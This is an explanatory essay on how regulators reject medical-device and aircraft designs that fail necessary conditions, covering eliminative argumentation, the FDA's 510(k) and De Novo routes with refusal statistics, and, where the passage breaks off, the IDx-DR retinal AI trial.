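# Rejecting unsafe designs by failed necessary conditions in the approval of medical AI and aircraft software

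## What a failed necessary condition shows, and what a pass does not

Many medical devices and nearly all aircraft need a public authority's permission before anyone may sell or fly them. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides on devices and the Federal Aviation Administration on aircraft. The authority often has no settled view of what the best design would look like, especially when the product runs on software trained on data. It can still reject a design if it has good evidence that the design lacks a property every acceptable design must have. Such a property is called a necessary condition, and a design that has it may still be unacceptable for other reasons. A screen is one or more necessary conditions that the authority checks before, or instead of, fully judging the design's merits.

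In *Eliminative Induction* (2013), Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein describe a device whose dose settings a nurse types on a keypad. The three researchers, at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, used the example to ask how much confidence a safety argument deserves. In an invented extension of their example, the authority requires unambiguous key markings. Many nurses enter the wrong dose in the trials because different people read the same marking differently, so the authority refuses the device.

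The authority holds that a design is acceptable only if its markings are unambiguous. This keypad's markings were ambiguous, so nobody had to compare it with other keypads, or design a better one, to reject it. Unambiguous markings don't show that a design is acceptable, because a keypad that has them might still register two digits for one press.

A screen also owes nobody a winner. Five keypads can go in and none come out. A hospital that must buy one of the five will end up with the least bad, but the authority holds each of them to the same condition and can send all five back. (If a screen rejects everything for years, somebody should ask whether the condition was necessary in the first place, or whether two of the conditions conflict.)

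People who disagree about what is good can often agree on what to exclude. Bajgar and Horenovsky (2023) base a proposal for regulating AI on this in *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation*. They separate safety constraints from positive goals, and ask how a system should not behave while leaving open the larger question of how it should. This reduces disagreement, but less than it appears to. They quote the political theorist Richard Bellamy's warning that even where practically everyone condemns a wrong, such as murder, people still disagree over how to interpret the right that forbids it. A requirement for "unambiguous markings" is open to the same kind of disagreement, because someone has to decide how many misreadings are too many, by which nurses and in what light.

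The case for rejecting a design that fails N also depends on N being necessary for safety. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, discuss a system with two redundant subsystems, either of which is enough for safety. "Subsystem A works" is therefore not a necessary condition, though it looks like one. An authority that refused the system because A had failed, while B was running normally, would be refusing a safe system.

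### Three results and three claims

Checking a necessary condition may show that the design fails it, that the design meets it, or neither, which leaves the result undecided. Bloomfield and his co-authors use the same three values in their software for checking safety arguments, where they are named false, true and unsupported. Evidence that fits a claim about as well as its opposite leaves the claim unsupported, however much evidence there is.

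Some failures are so large and certain that neither measurement error nor a disputed judgement would reverse them. "Clear negative" is a convenient name for these failures, but it isn't a regulator's term.

It's easy to misclassify a test result. Graydon's NASA report *Defining Baconian Probability for Use in Assurance Argumentation* (2016) reproduces an example from *Eliminative Argumentation*, a report by Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2015). The claim is that a system fails in fewer than one run in 1,000. To pass the test, the system must complete 4,603 runs, chosen at random to match real use, without a failure. A system with a failure rate of exactly one in 1,000 would do this only about 1% of the time (0.999^4603 ≈ 0.01), so passing the test is strong evidence for the claim.

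Now suppose one run fails. The maker has lost the proof. Has the system failed the condition? Consider a system twice as reliable as the claim requires, with one failure in 2,000 runs. It would show at least one failure in about 90% of such campaigns. A single failure in 4,603 runs therefore leaves the condition undecided, and an authority that called it a clear negative would be wrong. (For the far rarer failures that matter most in aircraft, nobody can run enough tests to get even this far.)

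Behind the three results stand three claims that people often run together:

- This design is unacceptable.
- Nobody has shown this design to be acceptable.
- The alternative is better.

Only a failed necessary condition supports the conclusion that a design is unsafe. Much less is needed to conclude that its safety hasn't been shown. Goodenough and colleagues sort the reasons for doubting a safety argument, which they call defeaters, into three kinds. Suppose a maker claims that nurses will not misread the keys on its keypad. A rebutting defeater is a counterexample to the claim, such as a nurse who misread a key. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence. For example, the experts may have reviewed an old version of the keypad. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the conclusion. The logs may be accurate and show no errors, but only because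 too few nurses took part. A sound rebutting defeater can show that the keypad is unsafe, while the other two kinds show only that the maker hasn't proved it safe.

Concluding that a design is unsafe because the argument for its safety has failed is a fallacy called denying the antecedent, and Bloomfield and colleagues warn against it. A maker might argue that if the review found no ambiguity and the logs show no errors, the keypad is safe. If the logs turn out to be worthless, the argument fails, but the keypad may still be safe. An authority can still refuse approval on that ground, and the FDA can turn a device down because the evidence falls short, without finding the device dangerous. The authority should say whether it found the device unsafe or the evidence inadequate.

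Third, a failed condition does not show whether patients are safer without the device. After a refusal, the hospital has to rely on an older device, or on a nurse with a syringe and a chart, and that may be worse. A refusal can therefore be right about the device and still lead to more deaths. Some rules include the comparison by requiring a new product to do no worse than one already on sale, but then someone has to produce evidence about both products.

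### The same test, passed and failed

Real tests make mistakes, so it helps to put numbers on them. The figures here are invented. Suppose that 30% of the designs that reach the authority are acceptable. Acceptable designs pass a certain test 98% of the time, and unacceptable ones pass it 60% of the time. Out of 1,000 designs:

| | Acceptable | Unacceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 294 | 420 | 714 |
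| Fail | 6 | 280 | 286 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

Bayes' rule gives the chance that a design is acceptable once the result is in. For a design that fails:

P(acceptable | fail) = (0.30 × 0.02) / (0.30 × 0.02 + 0.70 × 0.40) = 0.006 / 0.286 ≈ 2%

For a design that passes:

P(acceptable | pass) = (0.30 × 0.98) / (0.30 × 0.98 + 0.70 × 0.60) = 0.294 / 0.714 ≈ 41%

Failing lowers the chance that a design is acceptable from 30% to 2%, while passing raises it only to 41%, so a design that passes is still more likely to be unacceptable than acceptable. The 6 acceptable designs that fail are false rejections, and the 420 unacceptable ones that pass are false passes.

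A fail is stronger evidence than a pass. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend asking how probable the evidence would be if the claim were true, and how probable if it were false. An unacceptable design is 20 times as likely to fail as an acceptable one (40% against 2%), while an acceptable design is only about 1.6 times as likely to pass as an unacceptable one (98% against 60%).

If acceptable designs fail 20% of the time instead of 2%, and everything else stays the same, 60 acceptable designs fail alongside the 280 unacceptable ones. The ratio drops from 20 to 2. About 18% of the designs the authority refused (60 of 340) would be acceptable, so a failure would no longer clearly show that a design is unacceptable.

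If N is truly necessary, every acceptable design has it, so an acceptable design can fail only if the test misreads it. A failure rate as high as 20% among acceptable designs therefore means that the test is noisy or that some acceptable designs lack N. Repeating the test helps against noise, but an acceptable design that lacks N will fail every time.

How likely a failed design is to be unacceptable also depends on the share of submitted designs that are acceptable. If 90% of 1,000 submitted designs are acceptable, the sharper test, with its 2% error on good designs, fails 18 good designs and 40 bad ones. A failed design then still has a 31% chance of being acceptable. The same test gives clearer negatives when fewer of the submitted designs are acceptable.

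### Refutation, and why repeated passes add so little

The philosopher Karl Popper built his account of science on the same asymmetry. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934) he argued that no number of observations can prove a universal law, while a single contrary one can refute it. Safety requirements sometimes have exactly this universal form. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, writes the ideal requirement for a system M as

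for all inputs i: A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i))

The formula means that whenever an input satisfies the assumptions A about the setting, the system's output satisfies the guarantee G. (A no longer means "acceptable" here.) For a car, G might be that the system detects any pedestrian within a certain distance who is at least half visible. Missing one pedestrian under those conditions refutes the requirement, but it can't be proved by detecting pedestrians, even a million of them.

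Nobody can prove that formula for every input that might occur on the road, so Burton uses a weaker one, which requires the guarantee to hold on at least a minimum share of inputs, weighted by how often each occurs. A single missed pedestrian does not refute the weaker formula, so the authority needs enough misses to show that the true rate is too high. Popper noted that, strictly speaking, no finite run of observations contradicts a statement about probabilities, so scientists need a rule for when to treat a very improbable run as a refutation. A regulator's numerical cut-off is such a rule. Burton also points out that the failure rate engineers measure only approximates the one users will experience, because nobody knows exactly how often each situation occurs on the road.

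Repeating the same kind of test can expose a fluke, but more passes can't show that the result holds in circumstances the test never included. Graydon retells an example from the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen about Karl von Frisch's experiments on whether bees can tell colours apart. Von Frisch put sugar on a blue card and watched whether the bees came back to it. They might have been following a smell or a shape, and a hundred more returns to the same card would not have settled that, so he had to vary both.

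A long record of passes can lead people to stop looking for hazards, as happened with the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. One of these aircraft crashed in Afghanistan in 2006. *Incremental Assurance Through Eliminative Argumentation* (Diemert, Goodenough and colleagues, 2023) quotes the later inquiry, which found that everyone involved in the Nimrod's safety case (the written argument that it was safe) had assumed it was "safe anyway" because the fleet had flown for 30 years. Their work on the safety case became a paperwork exercise.

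### Striking out the alternatives

If failures are more informative than passes, one way to reach a positive conclusion is to reject every other option and approve what is left. Francis Bacon proposed something like this for science in 1620, and engineers now call the method eliminative argumentation. It works only if the list of options is complete and contains a good one, a condition that often goes unstated.

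Suppose four designs are submitted, each with an independent 30% chance of being acceptable, and three definitely fail. The fourth still has a 30% chance of being acceptable, although the last remaining design often gets more credit than it should. The three failures would prove the fourth acceptable only if someone knew in advance that at least one of the four was. Nobody knows that here, since before any failed, the chance that all four were unacceptable was 0.7^4, or 24%.

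Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein apply elimination differently, to the doubts about a single design. The maker lists every reason the keypad might be unsafe, then removes them one at a time. In their view, a successful test counts only for the particular doubt it removes. For the key markings, they list six doubts and remove four. The two that remain are that the nurses in the trial may not have been typical and that the conditions may not have been typical either. They write the result as 4|6, read "4 out of 6".

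This is a good discipline because it forces the maker to say what each test was for, but it has the same weakness as before. The argument is "we have dealt with all the design errors we identified, so the keypad is safe", and Goodenough and colleagues themselves raise the obvious doubt that some errors may have been missed. Diemert and colleagues concede that listing doubts only moves the question from whether the evidence supports the claim to whether anyone has thought of every doubt. An experienced team with a systematic method can make an oversight less likely, but some chance of one always remains.

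Bloomfield and colleagues describe an electrician who fits a new light, checks the bulb, the switch and the wiring, and finds all three fine. Those checks are enough to show that the light works now. If the customer also cares whether it will work next month, the list of checks is incomplete, and further checking of those three items will not reveal what is missing.

Scoring a claim by how many doubts have been removed does not solve this problem either. Graydon objects that the count treats all doubts as equally serious, which Cohen, who introduced the notation, had refused to do. Cohen ranked his tests by how likely each was to expose a false hypothesis, and used the notation only to rank hypotheses of the same kind. Graydon also cites an example from the Software Engineering Institute's own earlier work in which two ways of listing the doubts gave the same claim, on the same evidence,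 scores of 1|2 (one of two doubts removed) and 3|4. One doubt remained in both cases, and what that doubt is matters more than the score.

One real counterexample is enough to refuse a design, but approving a design by elimination depends on ruling out every doubt, including those nobody has thought of.

### When the test may be at fault

So far a failure has been a fact about the design. The French physicist Pierre Duhem gave the main reason for doubting this in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906). An experiment never tests a hypothesis alone, he argued. It tests the hypothesis together with everything the experimenter has assumed about the instruments and the conditions, and when the prediction fails, at least one of these is wrong, but the result doesn't tell the experimenter which. (Duhem also made the point about incomplete lists: a physicist can never be sure of having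 thought of every rival hypothesis, so refuting one doesn't prove another.)

The authority's full argument about the keypad is that errors will be rare if the design is acceptable, the logs are accurate, the nurses were typical and the trial used the current version. Errors were common, so at least one of those four conditions is false, but the design may still be acceptable. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein raise most of the doubts about the other three conditions as reasons to distrust a log with few errors, and those doubts apply equally to a log with many.

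*Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument* (Goodenough, 2015) lists what makers can do when evidence contradicts a claim that their system is safe. They can fix the system, restrict the claim (for example, by excluding use of the device under certain conditions), or argue that the reported error is not an error. The last option is Duhem's objection applied in practice, and it is sometimes correct.

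People can test the assumptions separately. They can compare the logs with a video of the trial, or run the same trial with an older keypad that has a good record in hospitals. The trial is suspect if the nurses do badly on that keypad too, but if they do well, the new design is more likely to be at fault. In the numerical example, the rate at which acceptable designs fail accounts for these doubts. Checking the logs gives the authority grounds for putting that rate near 2% rather than 20%, and so for calling the result a clear negative.

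Independent checks don't logically defeat Duhem's objection, since every check rests on assumptions of its own, but they make the objection harder to sustain. After a few of them, a maker who still blames the test has to suppose that several unrelated things went wrong together, all in ways that made the keypad look bad. Popper would accept a new assumption to rescue a theory only if it made the theory easier to test. By that rule, "the logs were faulty" is an excuse unless the maker then runs a second trial with better logs, which the keypad could also fail.

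### Asking for proof of safety

This does not settle what an authority should do with an undecided result. An authority that relies on a screen alone rejects only the designs that fail. The rest go on to the next stage, or onto the market if there is no next stage.

*Affirmative safety* (2024), by Wasil, Clymer, Krueger and colleagues, proposes the opposite default for high-risk AI. Developers would have to show regulators that their activities keep each kind of risk below a ceiling that the regulator sets. One model is nuclear power in the US, where developers must show that a reactor design's expected frequency of core damage is below once in 10,000 years. The paper's illustrative ceilings for AI include 1 in 100,000 for a major security risk from AI-enabled biological weapons. Under this rule, regulators would not approve an undecided design, or one that has only passed a screen, if the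 pass is as weak as the one in the numerical example. Starting from a 30% chance that a design is acceptable, it would take twelve different passes of that strength, with unrelated errors, to raise the chance above 99%.

The drawback is that perhaps no one can supply the proof. *Affirmative safety* concedes that, as of 2024, research into the inner workings of AI models had not yet produced findings that could meaningfully strengthen such a case, and that there were few formal guarantees for the most advanced systems. A strict authority would then have to refuse good and bad designs alike. Refusing them all is defensible where a mistake could kill thousands and nobody could undo it, but harder to defend for a device whose absence leaves patients with something worse.

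Affirmative safety is in a sense another necessary condition, with "the maker has supplied convincing evidence" in place of N. Bloomfield and colleagues note that an unsupported argument leaves the claim "the system is safe" open, but counts as a failure if the claim is "the argument establishes that the system is safe". The first claim is about the device and the second is about the application. A maker can therefore correct a failed application by supplying better evidence for the same device, whereas if the keypad itself has failed, it has to be changed.

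## The FDA's two gates for most medical devices

A company that wants to sell a new medical device in the United States usually has to notify the FDA at least 90 days beforehand. This notification is called a 510(k), after a section of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The company compares its device with a predicate, a similar device already legally on sale, and the FDA decides whether the two are "substantially equivalent". The Congressional Research Service's briefing *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA has authorised about 1,450 AI devices, most of them through the 510(k).

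Since 1976, devices have been divided into three classes by how much control they need, and a new device automatically starts in class III, the strictest. To sell a class III device, the maker normally needs premarket approval, which requires showing that the device is safe and effective in its own right. If the FDA finds the new device substantially equivalent to a predicate, it joins the predicate's class, usually a lower one. If the FDA finds it not substantially equivalent (NSE), it stays in class III and the company can't sell it yet.

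An application has to pass two gates. FDA staff first check that it is complete, then use a flowchart to compare the new device with a legally marketed one. The agency drew up the flowchart in 1986 and simplified it in its guidance *The 510(k) Program* (2014).

### The completeness check

At the first gate, FDA staff check only whether the application is complete and do not judge the device. They used to work through a checklist and could refuse to accept an application that lacked a required item. Since 1 October 2023, nearly every maker has had to use an electronic template called eSTAR, which shows which sections are unfinished. Staff then do a "technical screening" to confirm that the maker has filled it in properly. If staff do neither check within 15 days, the application counts as accepted.

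An application can fail here for trivial reasons. A company that reapplies after a refusal should cite the number of its earlier 510(k), and the FDA warns that it may turn the new application away if the number is missing. A missing number is a very clear failure of a necessary condition, but the condition concerns the paperwork.

Most companies correct the fault and resubmit. Of the 3,806 applications received in fiscal 2023 (October 2022 to September 2023) and checked at the first gate, FDA staff turned back 781 and later accepted 659 of those. These figures run to 30 June 2026 and come from the FDA's *Agenda for Quarterly Meeting on MDUFA V (FY 2023-2027) Performance* (2026). (MDUFA is the law under which device makers pay fees and the FDA commits to review times.)

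### The equivalence flowchart

The second gate consists of six questions.

| Decision point | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Is the predicate legally marketed? | Go to 2 | NSE |
| 2. Do the devices have the same intended use? | Go to 3 | NSE |
| 3. Do they have the same technological characteristics? | Equivalent | Go to 4 |
| 4. Do the differences raise different questions of safety and effectiveness? | NSE | Go to 5a |
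| 5a. Are the methods for testing the differences acceptable? | Go to 5b | NSE |
| 5b. Do the data demonstrate equivalence? | Equivalent | NSE |

A "no" at point 1, 2, 5a or 5b means refusal. At point 3, a "no" only means that the review continues, and at point 4, the maker wants a "no".

For point 1, a predicate qualifies if it was on sale before 28 May 1976 and doesn't need premarket approval, if the FDA has moved its type down from class III, or if it was itself cleared through a 510(k). A device that the FDA has removed from the market doesn't qualify. Without a valid predicate, the FDA has nothing to compare the new device with, so it finds the device NSE.

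Intended use, at point 2, means the general purpose of the device. A maker can name a new disease or group of patients without changing that purpose, unless the change raises questions that staff can't answer by comparing the device with its predicate. In one of the FDA's examples, the maker of a surgical tool cleared for destroying heart tissue wants to sell it as a treatment for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. The device is similar to its predicate, but the treatment involves destroying tissue along a maze of lines in the heart's upper chambers. This adds to the risk of damage, and only a clinical study could show whether patients get better. The FDA calls this a new intended use, so the device is NSE. Staff judge the purpose from the maker's proposed labelling, so a maker can sometimes avoid this refusal by claiming less.

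The technological characteristics in point 3 include materials, design, energy source and software. A new device is rarely identical to its predicate, so reviewers often go on to point 4.

At point 4, a question counts as different if it didn't apply to the predicate and poses a significant concern for the new device. Hospitals check their sterilisers with indicators that contain bacterial spores. In the older kind, a colour change or a glow means that bacteria have survived. The FDA describes a new kind in which the glow comes from an engineered piece of DNA. Some surviving bacteria might carry too little of this DNA to glow, and staff would then mistake an unsterile load for a sterile one. That problem could not arise with the predicate, so the new indicator is NSE. The FDA rarely refuses devices at point 4.

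Test results don't affect the decision until the last two points. If the methods for studying the differences are unacceptable (5a), the device is not substantially equivalent (NSE). If they are acceptable, staff ask whether the data show that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate (5b). The two devices don't need an identical balance of benefit and risk, as the FDA explains in *Benefit-Risk Factors to Consider When Determining Substantial Equivalence in Premarket Notifications (510(k))* (2018). Staff can weigh a higher risk against a larger benefit, or a smaller benefit against a lower risk. They consider how severe and how likely each harm is, how long the benefit lasts and, for a diagnostic device, how a wrong result would affect the patient.

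Two careful reviewers could disagree about a trade of that kind. Points 1, 2 and 4 work as a screen, but point 5b requires reviewers to judge the device's merits. They judge those merits relative to the predicate, so a clearance doesn't show that the device improves anyone's health.

### Ineligible, or not proved

The flowchart has five exits marked NSE (not substantially equivalent), and the FDA's 2014 guidance sorts them into two categories. In the first, the agency has found that the device can't go through a 510(k) because it has no predicate, has a new intended use or raises different questions of safety. In the second, the agency has found only that there isn't enough evidence to show equivalence.

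If a company's evidence falls short, the FDA asks for what is missing, typically more performance testing, and puts the application on hold until the company responds. If the response still isn't good enough and the FDA finds the device NSE, the company can submit a new 510(k) with better data.

More test data won't help an ineligible device. The guidance quotes a rule from *Premarket Notification Review Program*, the 1986 memorandum that introduced the flowchart. If an initial review clearly shows that a device is not substantially equivalent (NSE) because of its use or technology, the FDA's device center "will not review or require performance information in the 510(k)". The agency will look at test results only if the company applies by another route. The company can usually argue about the use or technology before the decision.

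A device with no predicate therefore clearly fails the legal test. Measurement error can't reverse the result, because the FDA hasn't measured anything. Refusals at points 2 and 4 are less clear, because staff must judge what counts as a new use or a different question.

None of these is a finding of danger. For example, the FDA's 1986 memorandum lists as NSE a machine that breaks up kidney stones with shock waves from outside the body. The predicate was an electrical probe that a surgeon passed into the bladder. Shock waves enter much of the body and might have affected the heart, lungs or abdominal organs, a question that the probe had not raised. The FDA had already approved such a machine through premarket approval in 1984, and shock waves became a standard treatment for kidney stones.

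The FDA found many new heart valves not substantially equivalent (NSE) to their predicates because of very slight changes in design. A small change might make a valve more likely to fracture but less likely to block, and there was no accepted method for comparing the two valves overall. Some of the refused valves may have been better than their predicates. According to the memorandum, the NSE findings were not due to valves being high-risk devices.

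A refusal for insufficient evidence means that nobody has shown the design to be acceptable. Some devices refused on this ground probably did fail. If a company's own trial clearly showed that its device did worse than the predicate, the answer at 5b would be "no", just as it would be after a trial with too few patients. An outsider who sees only the NSE decision can't tell whether the device was bad, badly tested or merely new.

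An FDA audit that predates the 2014 guidance found that about 10% of NSE decisions were due to new intended uses. Refusals at point 4 are also rare, so most refusals probably concern the evidence, though the guidance doesn't say what share were due to the lack of a valid predicate.

### A worked case: an AI device with no predicate

Suppose a company has written software that analyzes a patient's voice over the telephone and warns of fluid in the lungs, a sign of worsening heart failure. Suppose also that the software detected 90% of the cases that doctors later confirmed in a trial with 2,000 patients, and that nothing like it is on sale.

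The application is complete and passes the first gate. The company names as its predicate a cleared program that detects heart murmurs through an electronic stethoscope. That program is legally on sale, so the answer to point 1 is yes. Point 2 is harder because doctors use the murmur program to diagnose patients in a clinic, whereas the new software would screen people at home. The FDA lists both changes, from diagnosis to screening and from hospital to home, among those that deserve particular attention because they may create a new intended use.

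The company could claim less and offer the software only to doctors, for patients they are already examining. That might satisfy point 2, but point 4 would remain a problem. A cold changes a person's voice, and the software may do worse with accents that were scarce in its training data. Neither issue arose for a program that analyzes heart valve sounds.

Adding a second predicate wouldn't help. The company might try to match its device's purpose to the stethoscope program and its technology to a cleared voice-analysis program for speech therapists. The FDA calls this a "split predicate" and rejects it, because the comparison in points 1 to 4 has to use a single predicate.

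So the software is not substantially equivalent (NSE), and the FDA reached that result without weighing the 90% of cases the software caught in the trial. If it had caught only 40%, the letter could have been the same, because letters of this type typically leave out performance faults.

The company's next step is probably De Novo, the route for new types of device with low to moderate risk, and the letter will usually mention it if the FDA thinks the device may be eligible. Here the agency does study the trial. It asks whether general rules, together with special controls written for this type of device, would give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. A device with higher risk would need premarket approval instead. (Until 2012 a company needed an NSE decision before it could ask for De Novo at all, so some older refusals were little more than an entry ticket.)

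De Novo is a much harder route. The FDA accepted 72 requests from fiscal 2024 for review. It granted 29 and declined 18, and the other 25 were withdrawn or deleted.

If the FDA grants the request, the voice software can serve as a predicate. A rival with identical software could then file a 510(k) and get through points 1 to 4 easily, although a year earlier the same software would have been found NSE. A predicate is necessary for using the 510(k), but it can't be necessary for being safe, because whether one exists depends on what other companies have already brought to market.

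### Cybersecurity as a condition on every route

In 2022, Congress added a cybersecurity condition in section 524B of the same Act. It covers devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and have features that an attacker could exploit. The Congressional Research Service notes that this will include many AI devices. The maker must have processes that give reasonable assurance that the device and its related systems are secure. Its application must also include a plan for finding and addressing vulnerabilities after the device goes on sale.

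These are statutory grounds for refusal. The FDA announced that it would generally not turn applications away on this ground alone before 1 October 2023, to give companies time to prepare. Since then it has been able to refuse an application at the first gate if it lacks the required material.

These conditions also apply in De Novo and premarket approval, so the voice-software company couldn't avoid them by switching to De Novo. That makes them much closer to necessary conditions in the full sense. A program would be unacceptable, however accurate it was, if a stranger could switch off its warnings over the internet.

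A failure still means different things depending on which requirement the company missed. If the plan is absent, the application is incomplete and the company can write one. If reviewers find that anyone can log in to the device without a password, the device has to change. Meeting the plan requirement is weak evidence of security, since a company can write a good plan for a badly built product.

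### How many applications the FDA refuses

The FDA accepted 3,867 applications from fiscal 2025 for full review. By 30 June 2026 it had decided 3,377 of them and found 143 of those (4.23%) NSE. Companies had withdrawn 229, and the agency had deleted 157, which it does when a company stops responding. Six had closed in other ways, and 98 were still open.

The 4.23% is a share of formal decisions only. The FDA excludes applications that close without one from its performance figures, according to its *Performance Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025. There were 2.7 withdrawals and deletions for every NSE decision. Counting them all as refusals, along with the NSE decisions, would raise the share to 14% (529 of the 3,769 closed applications). That overstates refusals, because companies also withdraw when they run out of money or change their plans. But some presumably withdraw because they expect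 a refusal, so 4% is probably too low.

The share of devices found not substantially equivalent (NSE) differs greatly between the FDA's offices. Of the devices they decided on in fiscal 2025, the cardiovascular office found 13.48% NSE, while the radiology office, whose field has the most AI devices, found 1.08% NSE (5 of 461). Both figures include devices without AI.

The centre-wide rate for fiscal 2026 is only 1.35% so far, but this does not establish a trend because easy cases finish first. By the end of June, the FDA had decided 964 of that year's applications, and 1,450 were still open. These decisions took 87 days on average, compared with 141 for fiscal 2025. Most of the applications that need another round of data, which are more likely to be refused, are still open.

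### Does the template explain the fall at the first gate?

Refusals at the first gate dropped sharply between fiscal 2023 and 2024, while NSE decisions hardly changed.

| | Refused at first check, 2023 | Refused at first check, 2024 | NSE, 2023 | NSE, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole device centre | 20.52% | 5.40% | 4.55% | 4.66% |
| Ophthalmic, anaesthesia, respiratory, ENT and dental | 44.37% | 9.60% | 8.02% | 6.98% |
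| Neurological and physical medicine | 30.87% | 8.91% | 6.82% | 7.84% |
| Orthopaedic | 15.17% | 4.29% | 1.81% | 1.60% |
| Laboratory diagnostics | 13.89% | 5.31% | 4.09% | 4.10% |
| Cardiovascular | 10.24% | 3.23% | 6.95% | 8.10% |
| Radiology | 8.47% | 2.61% | 1.57% | 2.61% |

The timing suggests that the template caused the drop in refusals, since it became compulsory on the first day of fiscal 2024. Refusals also fell by similar proportions, between 62% and 78%, in each of the six offices in the table, which fits a single cause better than six separate improvements. They fell even though the FDA gained a new ground for refusal, cybersecurity, on the same day.

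De Novo requests offer a rough comparison, because the template didn't become compulsory for them until October 2025. Their first-check refusals fell in the same year anyway, from 30.11% to 14.29% (28 of 93 to 11 of 77). If 510(k)s had improved in the same proportion, their rate would have dropped to about 10% without any new rule, and the template would account only for the rest of the fall, to 5.40%. The De Novo numbers are small, though, and some of those applicants were already using the template by choice, so this comparison may well understate its effect. (Premarket approvals are no help here. Their first-check refusals went from nine to six.)

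It also isn't clear what the template improved. Technical screening replaced the older checklist at the same time, so staff were no longer applying the same test. Companies may have been sending better applications, or staff may have been checking for less, and the published rates can't separate the two. The centre-wide rate rose again to 7.20% in fiscal 2025 with the template still in force, so other things affect it too. The template probably explains much of the fall, but the figures don't show how much.

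The centre-wide rate of NSE decisions rose by only a tenth of a percentage point once more applications got through the first gate. One might expect a larger rise if that gate had been keeping out bad devices. In the ophthalmic and anaesthesia office, first-check refusals fell from 252 to 50, and NSE decisions also fell, from 36 to 31.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because most of the applications that staff turned back in fiscal 2023 reached the second gate later anyway. Only 122 of that year's 3,806 applications (3.2%) never got past the first gate, compared with 39 of 3,501 (1.1%) the next year, so the change let through about 2% more applications. If all of those had ended in formal refusals, the NSE rate would have risen by about two percentage points, and it didn't. Some could have been withdrawn instead, but withdrawals and deletions together rose only from 11.4% to 12.3%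 of accepted applications, which could be chance. The first gate may have been stopping a few bad devices, but there is no sign that it was stopping many.

### Refusals that nobody can look up

The FDA publishes how many devices it finds not substantially equivalent, but not which ones. Its list of AI devices covers only those it has authorised, and its public 510(k) database covers only those it has cleared. The quarterly figures don't separate AI from other devices, or ineligible devices from those with too little evidence. A refusal usually becomes public only if the company chooses to announce it or has to tell its investors.

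Nobody outside the FDA can therefore calculate how often it refuses AI devices. But over fiscal 2023 to 2025, its radiology office made 1,328 decisions on 510(k)s and found only 23 devices NSE, so it can't have refused more than 23 AI devices. Another 92 applications were withdrawn or deleted. If many AI devices in radiology are failing, most of their applications are being withdrawn or deleted rather than formally refused.

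The gap limits what research can show. In the previous section's invented example of 1,000 designs, an outsider would see only the designs that passed. Injuries and recalls might eventually expose some of the 420 false passes, but the 6 false rejections would stay hidden, so nobody could calculate how often the test fails a good design. Researchers who study the 1,450 authorised devices face the same difficulty. The FDA may have refused a dozen devices of some type for lack of a clinical trial, but researchers who see only the authorised ones, most of them without trials, might conclude that it doesn't insist on trials.

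A list of names alone would not fix this. Anyone who treated every device on it as unsafe would group the voice software, which the FDA refused because it had no predicate, with devices that did badly in trials. Researchers would also need the reason for each refusal, and even the FDA's letter for an ineligible device typically contains nothing about performance.

The FDA could publish much of the missing data without naming any company. It has audited its NSE decisions once before, and that audit produced the 10% figure for new intended uses. A new audit could report the reasons for refusal separately for AI devices and count the withdrawals that followed a warning from reviewers.

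## Preset accuracy floors for retinal and skin-lesion software

In De Novo review and premarket approval, the FDA can't rely on comparing a device with a predicate, so it has to judge how well the device works. For software that reads medical images, the company and the agency can agree on a minimum accuracy before the trial starts. This floor is a numerical necessary condition, and setting it early makes it hard for either side to change it after seeing the results.

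Accuracy here means sensitivity, the share of diseased cases that a test flags, and specificity, the share of healthy cases that it leaves unflagged. Preset targets for both influenced the FDA's decisions on IDx-DR, which detects eye disease in people with diabetes, and MelaFind, which helped dermatologists look for melanoma, a skin cancer. The agency authorised IDx-DR in 2018, three months after the company applied. It refused MelaFind in 2010 and approved it in 2011.

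### The IDx-DR trial

Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This damage is called diabetic retinopathy, and treatment works best if doctors find it early. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports that fewer than half of patients with diabetes keep to the recommended schedule of eye examinations. IDx built its software for primary care practices. Staff take two photographs of each eye, and the software either reports whether the patient has more than mild retinopathy or rejects the photographs as too poor. No specialist checks the result. The software was the first autonomous diagnostic AI that the FDA authorised in any field of medicine.

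IDx paid for the trial, and the FDA advised on its design. Between January and July 2017, ten practices enrolled 900 adults who had diabetes but no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. The staff who ran the camera had never photographed an eye and received four hours of training. Partway through, the researchers began seeking out patients with poorly controlled blood sugar to ensure there were enough diseased cases. An outside firm locked the software before the trial and kept IDx away from it until the data were final.

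Certified photographers took wider, stereoscopic pictures of the same eyes to establish who had the disease. Three expert readers in Wisconsin graded these pictures by majority vote, without knowing the software's results. A patient counted as diseased if the worse eye had reached level 35 on a standard severity scale or showed significant swelling near the centre of the retina. The comparison was demanding because the experts saw more than twice as much of the retina as the software did. An almost identical version of the software had reached 97% sensitivity in a laboratory study where experts graded the same images the software read.

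In the end, 819 patients had both a software result and an expert grade. The software flagged 173 of the 198 patients with the disease and cleared 556 of the 621 without it.

| | Result | 95% confidence interval | Published threshold | Value the trial tested against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% | 85% | 75% |
| Specificity | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% | 82.5% | 77.5% |

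(These results come from a statistical model, which adjusts the specificity for the extra high-risk patients. The raw figures are 87.4% and 89.5%.)

### What "met the floor" meant

Abràmoff and colleagues write that the system exceeded its endpoint of 85% sensitivity. *IDx-DR*, a copy of the FDA's decision summary on Innolitics' privately run website, also gives 85% and 82.5% as the "performance thresholds". But the lower bound of the confidence interval for sensitivity is 81.8%, so the data are compatible with a device that misses about 18% of diseased patients.

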